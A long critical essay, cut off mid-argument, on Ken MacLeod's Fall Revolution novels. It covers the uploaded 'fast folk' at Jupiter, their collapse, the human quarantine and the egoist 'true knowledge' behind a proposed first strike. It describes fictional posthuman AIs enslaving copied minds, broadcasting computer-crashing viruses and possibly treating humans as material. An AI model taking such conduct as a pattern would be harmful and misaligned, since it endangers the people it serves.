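# The fast folk and the quarantine of posthumans in Ken MacLeod's Fall Revolution novels

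## The four novels and the history they share

The Fall Revolution is a sequence of four science fiction novels by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod, published between 1995 and 1999. In its future history, some people copy their minds into computers near Jupiter, come to think thousands of times faster than biological humans, and break down. Their descendants survive inside the planet. About two centuries later, a human military force still guards Jupiter and destroys whatever rises from it. The main question in the third novel is whether that force should wipe out the descendants.

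MacLeod, born in Stornoway in 1954, took a degree in zoology, worked as a programmer, and was a Trotskyist activist in the 1970s and early 1980s. The SF Encyclopedia entry *MacLeod, Ken* describes him as an avowed socialist with a visible sympathy for libertarian thought. MacLeod told Winter (2014), in *Turbulent Years Ahead*, that the novels grew out of the years around 1990, when the Soviet bloc collapsed, Yugoslavia broke up and an American-led coalition fought Iraq over Kuwait. He was trying to make sense of those events using both Marx's theory of history and classical liberalism.

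### The books

*The Star Fraction* (1995) is set in a mid-21st-century Britain that has broken up into small, quarrelling territories. Glenn (2019), in *Diamond Age 75 (41)*, describes its hero, Moh Kohn, as a Trotskyist mercenary who stumbles into a revolution against the US/UN. The US/UN governs nobody directly but enforces laws, some of them secret, on a vast number of microstates. It forbids research into artificial intelligence and will kill to prevent a machine mind. Grossberg notes in *Ideological factions amid high-tech surveillance* that a rogue computer program is manipulating events, so the series has a machine mind from its first novel.

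*The Stone Canal* (1996) tells two stories in alternating chapters. One follows Jon Wilde from Glasgow in the 1970s onwards; the other begins when he wakes beside a canal on a distant planet, New Mars, remembering his own death. Walton (2015), in *Helical Construction in the Work of Ken MacLeod*, calls this a helix because both strands run forward in time, one set later than the other, and the reader takes them in together. Readers who want the history in order must wait until the last 60 pages to learn how people got from Earth to New Mars. Allbery (2023), in his review *The Stone Canal, by Ken MacLeod*, thought those pages were by far the best part of the book.

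*The Cassini Division* (1998) has one narrator and a much more linear plot. Ellen May Ngwethu, an officer of the force that guards Jupiter, sets out in 2303 to find a way through a wormhole to New Mars before the war she expects. *The Sky Road* (1999) goes back to two strands. In the earlier one, Myra Godwin, a disillusioned and very old communist, tries to save a small Central Asian state. In the later one, set centuries afterwards, a history student named Clovis plans to write her biography.

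The first two novels won the Libertarian Futurist Society's Prometheus Award for 1996 and 1998, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Prometheus Award*. *The Cassini Division* and *The Sky Road* were later finalists for it, and *The Sky Road* won the British Science Fiction Association's award. People have been amused ever since that a socialist author won libertarian prizes. In *News on libertarian fiction* (1998), the Libertarian Futurist Society quoted the novelist Ian Watson's remark that *The Star Fraction* was a success with American libertarians "despite being slightly left of Trotsky".

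American readers got the books in a different order. According to Walton's essay on the series for Reactor, *The Cassini Division* came first, in 1999, followed by *The Stone Canal*, *The Star Fraction* and *The Sky Road*. Many of these readers therefore met Ellen May's case for destroying the minds in Jupiter before they had read how those minds got there.

### Uploads, posthumans and the Singularity

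An upload is a person's mind copied from the brain and run on a computer. A posthuman is a being descended from humans or their machines whose abilities far exceed human ones. The two are distinct in the novels, though Ellen May conflates them. Wilde spends years as an upload in a robot body, and Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (43)*, gives the robot's grade as "human equivalent", meaning that he has roughly the abilities of the man he was copied from. The Jovians, the later inhabitants of Jupiter, are posthuman by any standard, but after untold generations of fast evolution it is doubtful that any of them is still a copy of someone who once lived on Earth.

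The Singularity is the point at which humans, or machines that humans have made, advance beyond what people today can understand. Olson's review *The Stone Canal* calls the events of that novel "a classic Vingean Singularity", after the American novelist Vernor Vinge. In June 2000, a reviewer on the page *Ken MacLeod* observed that Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* only alludes to the Singularity's consequences, whereas in *The Cassini Division* the posthumans appear and play a large part in the plot.

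In his review *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, Allbery (2023) could think of no other science fiction novel in which a sudden Singularity happens and unmodified humans then fight it to a standstill. Most writers, he says, treated the Singularity either as a near-total transformation or as something to stop before it began. In MacLeod's version, it happens to a few people, goes wrong for most of them, and leaves everyone else with a decision to make.

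### One past, two futures

MacLeod had no plan for a series when he began *The Star Fraction*. In his introduction to its American edition (2008), he writes that the four books can be read in any order, and that the last two present alternative futures of the mid-21st-century world he had first imagined. These futures diverge because one character makes a different decision in each. Farrell (2015) accordingly corrects himself from "history" to "histories" in describing the books' subject in *Rationalism and the True Knowledge*.

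The series gives one of its two futures more space than the other. The New Mars half of *The Stone Canal* leads straight into *The Cassini Division*, which continues its unresolved plot with some of the same characters. *The Sky Road*, which MacLeod wrote next, starts from the same 21st century but leads to a quiet, half-pastoral Scotland that is only now building a spaceship again. The long blockade of Jupiter is thus one possible result of the Fall Revolution, and nothing in the series marks either future as the true one.

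The timeline below follows the branch that leads to Jupiter. MacLeod's introduction dates the early events, and the opening chapter of *The Cassini Division*, reprinted in *Divisions* (2009), his omnibus of the last two novels, is the best guide to the later ones. Approximate dates are counted back from 2303.

- 2020s: A brief Third World War breaks out. Its instigators call it the War of European Integration.
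- 2020s to 2040s: The US/UN dominates a world of fragments, with lasers in orbit to back up its rules.
- Late 2040s: The Fall Revolution tries to throw off the US/UN and reunite the broken nations. One character later calls it "only a moment in the fall". Wilde dies on Earth in the same decade.
- Second half of the 21st century: The Outwarders, a faction of space settlers, leave for the outer solar system and upload themselves. They become the first fast folk, the name for minds that run much faster than biological ones.
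- About 2100: The fast folk take apart Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, and build the Malley Mile, a wormhole sixteen hundred metres across. Then most of them disintegrate, and others drift down into Jupiter. Kirkus Reviews has Wilde waking in a robot body fifty years after his death, as one of the slaves who build the wormhole, which fits this date.
- A few years later: A burst of radio-borne viruses from Jupiter crashes every computer in the solar system.
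- Around the same time: Wilde, his old rival David Reid and others, having freed themselves, escape through the wormhole and found New Mars, an anarcho-capitalist colony whose centre is Ship City.
- 22nd century: A dark age. Survivors blame capitalism for the Fall, the Greens for a plague called the Green Death, and the Outwarders for the Crash.
- By 2303: The Solar Union, an anarcho-socialist society, covers most of the inner solar system. Its military force near Jupiter, the Cassini Division, keeps the Jovians in. Wilde has been back from New Mars for five years.

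The Crash had several causes. Allbery points out that politics, religious fundamentalism and plagues also helped ruin Earth, so the fast folk were not entirely to blame. Ellen May gives a simpler account, in which the capitalist system ended, the Greens died out, and the Outwarders "had still to be dealt with".

### The people

Six characters carry most of the argument about the fast folk.

- Jon Wilde is an anarchist of the individualist, free-market kind. Some people blame him for losing the Third World War. After his death he exists in more than one copy, including a robot called Jay-Dub and a man in a cloned body.
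- David Reid is Wilde's friend and rival from Glasgow, a Trotskyist whom free-market ideas convert. He helps to lead the move into space and ends as the most powerful man on New Mars. Wilde holds him responsible for his death.
- Dee Model is an android on New Mars, and legally Reid's property. Her body is a clone of Wilde's wife, Annette. When she runs away, the abolitionists, who hold that nobody may own a conscious machine, take up her case for freedom.
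- Ellen May Ngwethu commands the ship *Terrible Beauty* for the Division. She looks about twenty and is more than two hundred. Her publisher's page, Hachette's *The Cassini Division* (2012), credits her with "centuries of experience, no morality and the true knowledge", the last being the Solar Union's philosophy of self-interest and power.
- Mary-Lou Smith is a delegate of the Solar Council, which speaks for the wider Union. She opposes the war party and wants to give the Jovians a chance.
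- Isambard Kingdom Malley is the physicist whose name the wormhole bears. He lives outside the Solar Union as a "non-cooperator", and Ellen May goes looking for him because Wilde refuses to tell her the way through.

Wilde's companion Meg comes up less often but is a useful test case. By her own account, her human personality runs on an artificial intelligence, which would make her the only independent AI on Earth. Ellen May likes her but finds the thought of her troubling.

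### Why the books can hold several positions at once

In the 2008 introduction, MacLeod calls history the trade secret of science fiction and adds that "theories of history are its invisible engine". He has Marx's theory in mind, in which technology changes faster than law and custom, and the mismatch produces upheaval. Society then either advances to an arrangement with more room for the new technology or cuts the technology back to fit the old arrangement. If it cuts the technology back, society may regress too.

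He sets this against an argument from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. Without private property there is no exchange, without exchange there are no prices, and without prices nobody can tell a worthwhile project from a wasteful one. Marxists take the first theory as a reason to expect socialism, while Mises meant the second as a proof that socialism cannot work. MacLeod thought both could be right. He says the question "What if capitalism is unstable, and socialism is impossible?" haunts the first novel.

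A writer stuck on that question has reason to try more than one answer, and the series reads as if MacLeod did. Socialism works in the Solar Union, and capitalism without a state works on New Mars, at least for those who aren't owned by someone else. MacLeod also put some of himself into both rivals, Wilde and Reid. In *Response*, MacLeod (2015) says that he gave Wilde individualist anarchism and drew on his own notes and diaries for Wilde's Glasgow years. He also says that Reid's long worry over the Mises argument had been his own since the 1970s.

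According to the SF Encyclopedia, the books' most striking feature is "their sense of pluralism", which is rare in the genre. It describes them as venues for genuine debate, where a question may have more than one right answer. Walton, writing for Reactor, agrees that the text takes no position. In her reading, the capitalist criticism of communism and the communist criticism of capitalism are both entirely true in this future.

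Allbery came to the series for its politics but found almost no meaningful political discussion in the first two books, only tactics and background. He also could not believe in either the Solar Union or New Mars as a stable society for large numbers of people. His complaint is fair about the institutions, which MacLeod mostly leaves unexplained. It applies less to the dispute over the fast folk, where even Allbery grants that the reader gets reasons to think Ellen May right and reasons to think her wrong, and that the books sustain that tension.

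Although the novels are pluralist, MacLeod has an opinion of his own. He told Winter that if godlike posthumans indifferent to humanity ever existed, people ought to strike first. But he gave that opinion to a narrator whom other characters contradict and whose judgement the reader has reason to doubt.

From the first chapter, Ellen May faces the problem of what to do about minds that people can neither match nor read. The Division has enough firepower to have flattened every state in Earth's history, but after two hundred years it still does not properly understand how its enemies took Ganymede apart. It has the same trouble on a smaller scale with Wilde and Meg, two guests at a party who have both been in the hands of the fast folk. The Division has questioned them at length and watched them for five years, and Ellen May is still not certain that they are only what they seem to be. She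 even wonders what it would be like to have to burn them from orbit, without warning, as an infection. She cannot confide in Wilde, because if he is not what he claims, the truth might set off something worse. He will not help her, because he thinks the Division wants to seize New Mars.

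## How the fast folk are made, speed up and collapse

The fast folk began as human beings, though some of those whose minds ended up at Jupiter had not agreed to go. By the time Jon Wilde dies in the 2040s, computers can record the contents of a brain, and engineers are developing nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom. EmBe, a German reader reviewing *The Stone Canal* on Goodreads, describes the fast folk as recorded minds that run on nanotechnological hardware and keep developing at great speed.

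A recorded mind does nothing until somebody runs it. Its owner can store it, run it in a machine, or grow a clone and write the memories into the new brain. The same recording can be used more than once. In *Identity, anarchy, robots with rights and space colonization*, Grossberg (2020) points out that this complicates identity and ownership, since several copies of one personality can go into "working infrastructure". Tim Hicks, another Goodreads reviewer, lost count of the versions of Wilde at four or five.

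Wilde goes through all three conditions. He is dead for fifty years, then works at Jupiter as a mind in a robot, and the robot later grows the man who wakes beside the canal on New Mars. According to the page *Ken MacLeod*, that man has Wilde's memories only up to his death. He knows nothing about what happened at Jupiter, so, like the reader, he doesn't know at first how anyone reached New Mars.

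### Volunteers and forced labourers

The Outwarders uploaded themselves willingly. According to the Kara.Reviews review of *The Cassini Division*, they believed that a mind stays conscious when moved to a computer, which Ellen May denies, and that life there is generally better than life in a body. In a mailing list post, *Re: MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Sullivan (2000) describes them as people who had bragged about the coming extinction of the human race and the dismantling of the planets, including Earth. He identifies them with the Extropians, a real movement of the 1990s that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Farrell also calls them Extropians, though more rudely, and adds that they fled the inner solar system after committing "some mid-level atrocities".

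Other people went to Jupiter as forced labour. The Kara.Reviews review opens with the possibility that you could be left behind by the Singularity or, worse, have your mind copied by force and the copy put to work building a wormhole. Wilde, the best-known example, works in a robot body and takes orders from Reid, the man he blames for his death. According to Kirkus Reviews, the builders' real masters are the "macros", large clusters of computerised posthuman minds.

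Wilde also lives as a man in a simulated world inside the robot's processor. Goodreads reviewers are weak authorities on their own, but two of them describe this independently. EmBe says Wilde exists virtually while he steers a robot at the wormhole site, and Nik picks out "his virtual life" inside the robot worker's processor as a highlight of the book. Allbery reports that the male characters are at one point assigned sex slaves, and that the protagonist's becomes his loyal and permanent companion. This is Meg, the artificial woman whom Ellen May meets at the party two centuries later. Wilde is therefore given a slave while he is a slave himself. Allbery is sure MacLeod disapproves of the arrangement but still finds it too comfortable for the hero.

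Accounts differ about who exploited whom. In the Kirkus account, the macros use the workers. The page *Ken MacLeod* says that one group of humans became posthuman and another group used them to reach a distant star. Both can be right if they describe different moments. The workers built the wormhole under compulsion, then went through it after the macros had collapsed.

A working copy like Wilde has moved less far from ordinary human life than the fast folk have. In *Re: MacLeod's Cassini Division*, part of the same mailing-list discussion as Sullivan's comments, the economist Robin Hanson observed that the novel portrays machines that look and think like humans as acceptable. Its horror, he noted, is directed at uploads that leave behind "the human form, environment, speed, and styles of thought". The macros have given up all four. Wilde, in his robot, has lost the human form, but he keeps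 a version of the environment and still thinks like Jon Wilde.

### What a thousandfold speed-up means

Speed is the easiest of the four to reason about, because the time a mind experiences is clock time multiplied by its speed-up. Kirkus Reviews and Kara.Reviews both put the speed-up at thousands of times. The table's illustrative figures, which do not come from the novels, assume a speed-up of 1,000, at the low end of that range.

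| Event | Time for humans | Time for a mind 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm moves a girder into place | 10 seconds | nearly 3 hours |
| A radio question goes from Jupiter to Earth and an answer comes back | about an hour and a half | about 2 months |
| A committee reaches a decision | 1 day | nearly 3 years |
| An interval of "a few years", taken as three | 3 years | 3,000 years |
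| The time from the wormhole to Ellen May's mission | 200 years | 200,000 years |

The first row suggests why minds that could take a moon apart might still want slaves. Girders don't move any faster because the mind directing them thinks faster. A macro steering a robot arm would experience each swing as hours of waiting, whereas a copy running at human speed would just find the job dull. The reviewers don't give this reason, but it fits the division of labour they describe, in which posthuman minds are in charge and human minds work on the site.

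The middle rows help explain how the Outwarders lost touch with everyone else. Any exchange with Earth would feel like correspondence by sailing ship, and human institutions would seem to stand still. The Outwarders also changed quickly by human standards. In the opening chapter of *The Cassini Division*, Ellen May recalls that only a few years before the great works at Jupiter, they had been arguing politics with her side in cramped, "sweaty" early space habitats. At a thousand times human speed, five years would feel like five thousand, roughly the time since writing was invented.

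The 200,000 years in the last row are a large part of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed, but they belong to a lineage, and no single Jovian has lived through them. Farrell notes that the Jovians die or evolve into new beings very quickly, which also affects how far a promise from one of them can be trusted. Nor does more thinking time translate directly into more power, since physical experiments take the same time however fast the experimenter thinks. The page *Ken MacLeod* describes the posthumans passing centuries in "a sort of dream state". If so, they were dreaming for much of the 200,000 years, and that time counts for little.

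### Ganymede, the probe and the wormhole

Before they broke down, the fast folk did three things human science could not explain: they took Ganymede apart, opened the wormhole and, as Allbery notes, launched an interstellar probe that broke every law of physics humans knew.

Ganymede is wider than the planet Mercury. By a rough calculation, again not from the books, pulling apart a body of Ganymede's mass against its own gravity takes about 3 × 10²⁹ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in roughly a quarter of an hour, and human civilisation would take about half a billion years to use it at the present rate. The remains went into orbit. Jupiter's real ring is very faint, and Sullivan points out that the ring in the novel is more substantial because of the debris. Ellen May says it contains machinery as well as rubble.

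The wormhole was originally inside this ring but is now well outside it. At sixteen hundred metres, it is nine metres short of the mile in its name. Its far end is distant in both time and space. Hachette calls the wormhole a bridge "to the far future", and the page *Ken MacLeod* places New Mars in another era.

The probe may explain why the wormhole leads to a later era. Physicists who have studied wormholes theoretically expect a time difference between the two mouths if one travels at close to the speed of light while the other stays at home. Less time passes for the travelling mouth, so a person who enters at home comes out in the future, as measured outside the wormhole. If the fast folk's probe towed one end of the wormhole to another star, it would have created a bridge to a later era. This is a guess, but it would make two of the three great works parts of one project.

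Glenn credits the wormhole to the fast folk, while Kirkus says Wilde and his fellow slaves built it. These accounts are compatible, since the fast folk used slaves to build it. The slaves' role matters to the politics of the later books because the people who settled New Mars had been forced to build the wormhole they left through, and the fast folk had owned some of them.

### The breakdown

Most of the fast folk collapsed soon after these works. The cause is the least settled point in the history, and how much weight each explanation carries depends on who gives it.

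Ellen May offers three explanations for the collapse in MacLeod's opening chapter. The fast folk's minds may have run into some limit on processing speed, or they may have attained enlightenment, or perhaps they "simply wandered". She doesn't choose between them. She does say that the survivors who sank into Jupiter's atmosphere "re-established some kind of contact with reality" there, which implies that they had lost it. Her guesses carry authority because she lived through the period and has spent a very long career studying the fast folk, but she is also their enemy and, after two centuries, still doesn't know what happened to them.

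Critics tend to describe the fast folk in terms of illness and sleep. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Cassini Division* (1999) calls the inhabitants of Jupiter "godlike, possibly insane former humans". The writer and critic Damien Broderick asked whether they were dangerous beings "trapped in psychotic virtual realities" and likely to emerge at any moment, or successors whom humanity should welcome. Molloy (2000) preserves his description in a reply, *Re: MacLeod's Cassini Division*, and answers that welcoming them would hardly make them less dangerous. Kara.Reviews says the builders of the wormhole "lapsed into senescence", the decline of old age. In the Kirkus summary, the macros destroy themselves.

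These versions overlap. From outside, the same mind could be described as having wandered off from the world, being shut up in a simulation, or dreaming. All three involve self-absorption, which is plausible at the speed these minds run, because to a being for whom the universe has nearly stopped, anything happening inside its own computer will be more interesting. Madness is a stronger claim, and the critics who make it hedge it or put it as a question. It is safest to treat insanity as their reading and loss of contact with reality as Ellen May's report.

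The cause of the collapse would matter to anyone planning for the future. If the fast folk hit a physical limit, any later minds of the same kind should hit it too, and humanity could wait for the Jovians to fail. If they reached enlightenment, the breakdown was a departure rather than a failure. If the first uploads went wrong through inexperience, their descendants may have learned how to avoid it. Broderick leaned toward this last explanation, calling the horrific uploads "a kind of botched first pass" in a passage that Hanson (2000), also in *Re: MacLeod's Cassini Division*, quotes and answers. On that view, their fate resulted from bad early engineering and would be weak evidence about fast minds in general.

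Sullivan instead argues that the Jovians threaten humanity because they are selfish and aggressive, like the people they come from. He supports this by pointing to the fast minds in *The Star Fraction*, which had other origins and were, in his words, "innocent and angelic" before their destruction. His comparison usefully shows that the series contains more than one kind of machine mind. But inheritance is a doubtful explanation for the Jovians of 2303, because their ancestors' temperament would have had to survive intact through a general collapse and a couple of hundred thousand years of subjective history. Danny Reviews (2003), in *The Cassini Division*, credits them with only "some continuity with their past", and Farrell calls them distant descendants of the first uploads.

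### The viruses

A few years after the breakdown, the survivors in Jupiter sent out their burst of radio-borne viruses. In MacLeod's text, Ellen May says the viruses "failed to take over, but managed to crash" every computer in the solar system. She reads the burst as a failed attempt at conquest that wrecked human civilisation as a by-product. She may be right, but the facts she reports would also fit a clumsy attempt at contact.

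A radio signal can infect a computer because a receiver has to process whatever arrives. If the processing has a flaw, a cleverly made signal can make the machine treat incoming data as instructions. A sender with thousands of years of subjective time to look for flaws would probably find some. The page *Ken MacLeod* says the signals were "memetic" as well as electronic and damaged the minds of people who picked them up on receivers, but Ellen May's summary of the Crash mentions only computers.

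Two centuries after the burst, the viral programs are still radiating from Jupiter, so electronic computing and radio remain hazardous and the Division relies on mechanical computers. Hachette adds that the viruses keep most of the solar system's resources out of human reach.

Some reviews describe the minds at Jupiter as dormant, which is hard to reconcile with the continuing virus broadcast. Kara.Reviews calls them "slumbering" and says they have only now begun evolving again. Allbery describes a Division that has spent a century in close combat with hostile AI and destroys any remnant or probe that rises out of the atmosphere. The broadcast might be automatic, but the probes suggest that something down there was awake at least some of the time.

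The dates also make it harder to say who was to blame for the Crash. Ellen May says the burst came from the remnant in Jupiter, some years after most of the builders who took Ganymede apart had disintegrated. At a thousandfold speed-up, those years would put thousands of years of experience between the builders and the senders, so the two groups may have had very little in common. Her claim that the Outwarders brought the Crash treats them as one group.

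### Why there was anyone left to resist

The breakdown makes the rest of the story possible. Allbery credits MacLeod with seeing that life beyond the Singularity need not be "uniform in intent" and can suffer baffling collapses and reversals, which humans can exploit. The fast folk did not act as one body even in disaster, since most disintegrated while others drifted down into the planet. The disaster also struck just when they had completely outclassed humanity.

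Humans did not cause it, and could not use it at once because the Crash and the dark century followed. It gave them time, but by the speed arithmetic the Jovians got a thousand times more, so a head start in thinking cannot be what keeps the two sides level. Jupiter's gravity probably helps. The planet's escape velocity is about 60 kilometres a second, the highest of any planet in the solar system and more than five times the Earth's, and thinking faster does not reduce it. The stalemate is still uneasy, because it rests on an unexplained accident that may or may not happen to the Jovians again.

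### Three groups called by one name

Characters and reviewers use "fast folk" for three populations, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The first fast folk are the uploaded Outwarders and the macros they formed, most of whom died soon after the wormhole was finished. The Jovians of 2303 are the survivors' distant descendants and had no part in building the wormhole.

The third population is on New Mars, where Allbery says there are fast folk "in storage at the other end of the Malley Mile". If "storage" has its usual meaning, these minds are not running, so they haven't aged or evolved. They would be far closer to the first fast folk than the Jovians are, and would have had no chance to learn from the collapse. The ordinary human dead on New Mars are a separate group, each kept as a data record and a gene sample.

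The Publishers Weekly (2000) notice of *The Stone Canal* wrongly says that New Mars's "real labor is done by the 'fast folk,'" which it describes as nanotech-based machines that evolve faster than humans. Allbery and EmBe both say that the fast folk are in storage. The page *Ken MacLeod* adds that New Mars mistrusts artificial intelligences, which would be odd if the colony relied on the most dangerous kind for all its work. New Mars does depend heavily on robots, some of them conscious, and Hachette's page for the novel says that there "the machines know their place". Publishers Weekly seems to have mistaken these robots for the fast folk.

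According to EmBe's review, the colonists on New Mars must contact the fast folk and get their help to bring the recorded dead back to life. Anyone there who wants a dead wife or friend back therefore has a strong reason to wake the stored minds, which are the kind that once ran the slave gangs at Jupiter. The Division can shoot at anything that leaves Jupiter, but it has no guns at the New Mars end of the wormhole.

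## The case for quarantine and destruction

Ellen May Ngwethu wants to end the blockade of Jupiter by killing everything inside it. This defence has held for two centuries, so her case for giving it up depends partly on how it works and how much longer it can last.

### How the quarantine works

The Solar Union has to contain both matter and information, and it uses a different defence against each.

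The Division defends against physical objects with forts in orbit around Jupiter, which Hachette calls the front line of the conflict. It also occupies Callisto, the outermost of Jupiter's four large moons. From there, according to Speculiction's *Review of The Cassini Division by Ken Macleod* (2013), its officers guard the wormhole and a hive-like construction on the planet, and destroy any remnant or probe that rises out of the atmosphere. They don't have to judge a probe's purpose before firing, which suits a force that cannot read its enemy's intentions but means it would also shoot down a peaceful envoy.

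Forts cannot stop a virus sent by radio from Jupiter, which reaches the Earth in less than an hour. The Union has therefore got rid of the machines that such a virus could infect. Its computers are mechanical and chemical, and Allbery describes the Division's as "mechanical non-Von-Neumann machines" with nanometre-scale parts. One reader on the Goodreads page for *Die Cassini-Division* compares them to the work of Charles Babbage, the Victorian mathematician who designed a programmable computer made of gears.

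The phrase "non-Von-Neumann" suggests why the defence works. Most present-day computers follow a design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, which keeps instructions and data in the same memory, so a virus that arrives as data can run as a program. Babbage's Analytical Engine would have read its instructions from punched cards and held its numbers on columns of wheels, so a number could not become an instruction. Allbery does not say how closely the Division's machines follow Babbage's plan. Even if they do not keep instructions and data apart, radio waves have no effect on gears, so somebody would have to feed the virus in by hand.

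The Union's safer machines are slower, as Kara.Reviews points out. Their very small parts have very short distances to travel, which should recover some of the speed. Still, humans already think a thousand times more slowly than the Jovians, and they have also had to give up their fastest machines. In effect each side confines the other, since the Jovians cannot leave Jupiter and humans cannot safely use radio, electronics or most of the solar system's resources.

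### The unguarded end of the wormhole

The fast folk in storage on New Mars are outside all these defences. If the colonists woke them to get their own dead back, and the fast folk again ran a thousand times faster than humans, they would do about 80 years of thinking every month and have a planet's worth of material to work with. The Division's guards at the near mouth of the wormhole might not find out until something came through.

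Even if an attack on Jupiter killed every Jovian, the means of starting again would remain on New Mars, in the hands of people the Division regards as deranged capitalists. Ellen May therefore needs a route through the wormhole while her colleagues prepare for war. According to Publishers Weekly, during her mission the Division prepares to destroy the posthumans without warning. A Goodreads reader says the last leg of the mission is meant to prevent another Singularity on New Mars.

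With Wilde silent, her best hope is Malley, who worked out the mathematics behind the wormhole, and the Union's safety comes to depend on him. He has declined to join the Union and now lives among London's non-cooperators, who still use money. Speculiction says that she has trouble finding him and more trouble persuading him.

### The true knowledge

Ellen May's reasons come from the true knowledge, the Solar Union's founding philosophy. The statistician Cosma Shalizi quotes her account of its origins in *The free development of each is the condition of the war* (2015). Japanese and Korean bonded labourers, whom their employers called contract employees, created it. Their labour camp's library held works by Marx, Engels, Darwin and Nietzsche. It also had Herbert Spencer, who applied evolution to society; Joseph Dietzgen, a tanner and self-taught philosopher; and Max Stirner, a German egoist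 who held that nobody owes anything to God, the state or humanity. The employers had kept out all 20th-century thought as either decadent or subversive.

The labourers joked that these books were the last word in modern thought, and the name they chose means "modern enlightenment" in Korean. MacLeod adds that the camp was anarcho-capitalist, and that its prisoners, who had learned about self-interest from the employers who profited from it, would have understood their philosophy as a collective enterprise from the start.

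The doctrine starts from the claim that living things survive by breaking down and using other matter, including other living things, so all life is aggression and successful life is successful aggression. It holds that the universe contains only matter, forces, space and time, which together make power, and that nothing has value except to somebody. People are free to do whatever they have the power to do, and if they want to thrive they had better do what serves their interests. People whose interests conflict test their power against each other, while those whose interests coincide should work together against everyone else.

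Shalizi supplies the missing steps from this view to socialism, starting with the power of numbers. Philosophers who celebrate power often complain that the mediocre masses drag down the magnificent few. If the masses can do that, they are more powerful than the few, and anyone who respects power should respect them. A worker who is weak alone but strong in a union has a selfish reason for solidarity.

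He next uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two parties would both do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. In his version, Alice and Babur are bandits who can raid together or turn on each other.

| | Babur cooperates | Babur betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | Each takes $1,000 | Alice loses $500, Babur takes $2,000 |
| Alice betrays | Alice takes $2,000, Babur loses $500 | Neither takes anything |

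If two bandits will meet only once, each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If they expect to go on raiding together, with no last raid in sight, each does better by cooperating until the other cheats. Over ten raids, two bandits who do this take $10,000 each, while one who cheats on the first raid takes $2,000 and then nothing, because the other will not cooperate again.

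The table leaves out the villages the bandits rob. Shalizi chose bandits to show that two parties can cooperate in preying on a third. He also concludes from the research that cooperation lasts only where it serves each side and each is strong enough to hurt the other for cheating. Ellen May says much the same when she boasts that the Union founded "our peace on our capacity for mutual destruction". Humans of roughly equal strength can live as socialists on these terms, but a rival who will soon be too strong to punish has no reason to keep to them, and the doctrine then prescribes war.

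Another passage in the novel explains why parents look after babies, who cannot retaliate. In what the passage calls "the second iteration of the true knowledge", infants and many animals have power over us because natural selection has made us value them so much that we cannot even wish to stop. In a comment on Shalizi's essay, a reader named Matt calls this a cop-out, since people in this future have left natural selection behind and could rewire whom they care about. His objection damages the doctrine as a basis for human society, but it helps Ellen May's case against the Jovians, because the first uploads' descendants have had ample time to lose any fondness for humans that the uploads took with them.

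The step from "good for me" to "good for us" is harder to defend. Shalizi supposes that the Sheenisov, the Sino-Soviet army that took up the doctrine once it had left the camps, reached working-class solidarity by a leap he calls "plausible but not absolutely compelling". The same premises could justify a weak person in obeying a strong master, and a ruler in conceding nothing except out of calculation. They also don't explain the Division. Farrell notes that its members are willing to die protecting the Union, which is strange for strict egoists, and he calls them rationalisers, part-time altruists who give selfish reasons for what they do.

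In a note written years before his essay, Shalizi found a more modest use for the doctrine, as a fail-safe in ethics. He reasoned that no cynic can argue people out of a kindness they can justify on premises this bleak. He doubted that MacLeod believed the doctrine, and thought that he himself would probably stop believing it within a week.

### Where MacLeod found it

Shalizi suspected that MacLeod had reached the true knowledge through Trotsky, who argued that a means is justified if it really helps to free humanity, regardless of official morality. Shalizi also pointed to Spinoza, who held that a person's rights extend exactly as far as that person's power. Neville Morley argued for Thucydides as a source, but gave up the idea when he heard that MacLeod had never read Thucydides.

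In his reply, MacLeod says his route owed little to any of these. In 1997 he had written two novels and left his characters in a communist utopia he hadn't planned. He was working at Edinburgh University, where he got to know Svein Olav Nyberg, a mathematician who admired Stirner and ran an online journal called *non serviam*. Through the journal he discovered Sid Parker, a self-taught English egoist, and through Parker, Dora Marsden, an early 20th-century feminist editor. MacLeod says Marsden "essentially invented" the true knowledge.

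The resemblance is close. In *The Illusion of Anarchism* (September 1914), Marsden wrote that all growing life is aggressive, since growing means taking up more room, and that "the world falls to him who can take it". She called a person who pursues their own interests with every weapon available an "archist", and thought everyone was born one. In her view, churches, humanitarians and anarchists all try to talk people out of it. Her last paragraph applies the idea in a left-wing way, arguing that the poor will solve their own problems once they see that it is "only seemly to want the earth".

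The other ingredient was a line from Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers*, where a teacher tells his class that "the franchise is force, naked and raw". MacLeod combined it with Marsden's and Parker's ideas while pacing the quay at South Queensferry. He reasoned that if a vote is a form of force, an egoist who would gain from socialism should vote for it without embarrassment, and socialism can rest on might instead of morals. He wanted a tough-minded defence of the moderate social democracy he supported in practice. By his own account, the true knowledge, which Ellen May takes much further, began as an argument for something like a welfare state.

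Marsden would also have found something to mock in Ellen May. In her essay, Marsden ridicules the humanitarian who lets every other creature stand or fall by its strength but declares that "MAN must be immune". Ellen May doesn't claim that the universe grants humans this immunity, yet she also sets the human species apart and rarely explains why the species should be the boundary.

### The argument for striking first

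Set out in steps, her case runs as follows.

1. The Jovians' interests will clash with those of humans.
2. Humans cannot verify what the Jovians want.
3. The Jovians' power will grow.
4. Humans can destroy them now and will not be able to later.
5. "Good" means good for us.
6. Therefore humans should strike first.

The prediction of a clash rests on a mixture of past harm, theory and prejudice. The first fast folk did use slaves, and viruses from Jupiter later shut down nearly every computer on Earth. A reader called Luke, commenting on Shalizi's essay, says that slave-driving, mass-murdering posthumans would be first against the wall in his revolution even if he were a Kantian, so a person can want them stopped without accepting the true knowledge. But the Jovians of 2303 did none of this. Their ancestors' record may be evidence of what such minds could do, but it doesn't justify punishing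 them for it.

The theoretical part of the case comes from the claim that all life feeds on other matter. Kara.Reviews describes the worry that posthumans may, even without hating anyone, see ordinary people as wasted material that could be converted into "smart matter", the programmable material on which posthuman minds run. A Goodreads reader quotes a speech from the novel in which a posthuman voice offers humans a milder future "on wildlife reserves, like the other interesting animals". Even there, people would be safe only as long as the posthumans chose to keep them.

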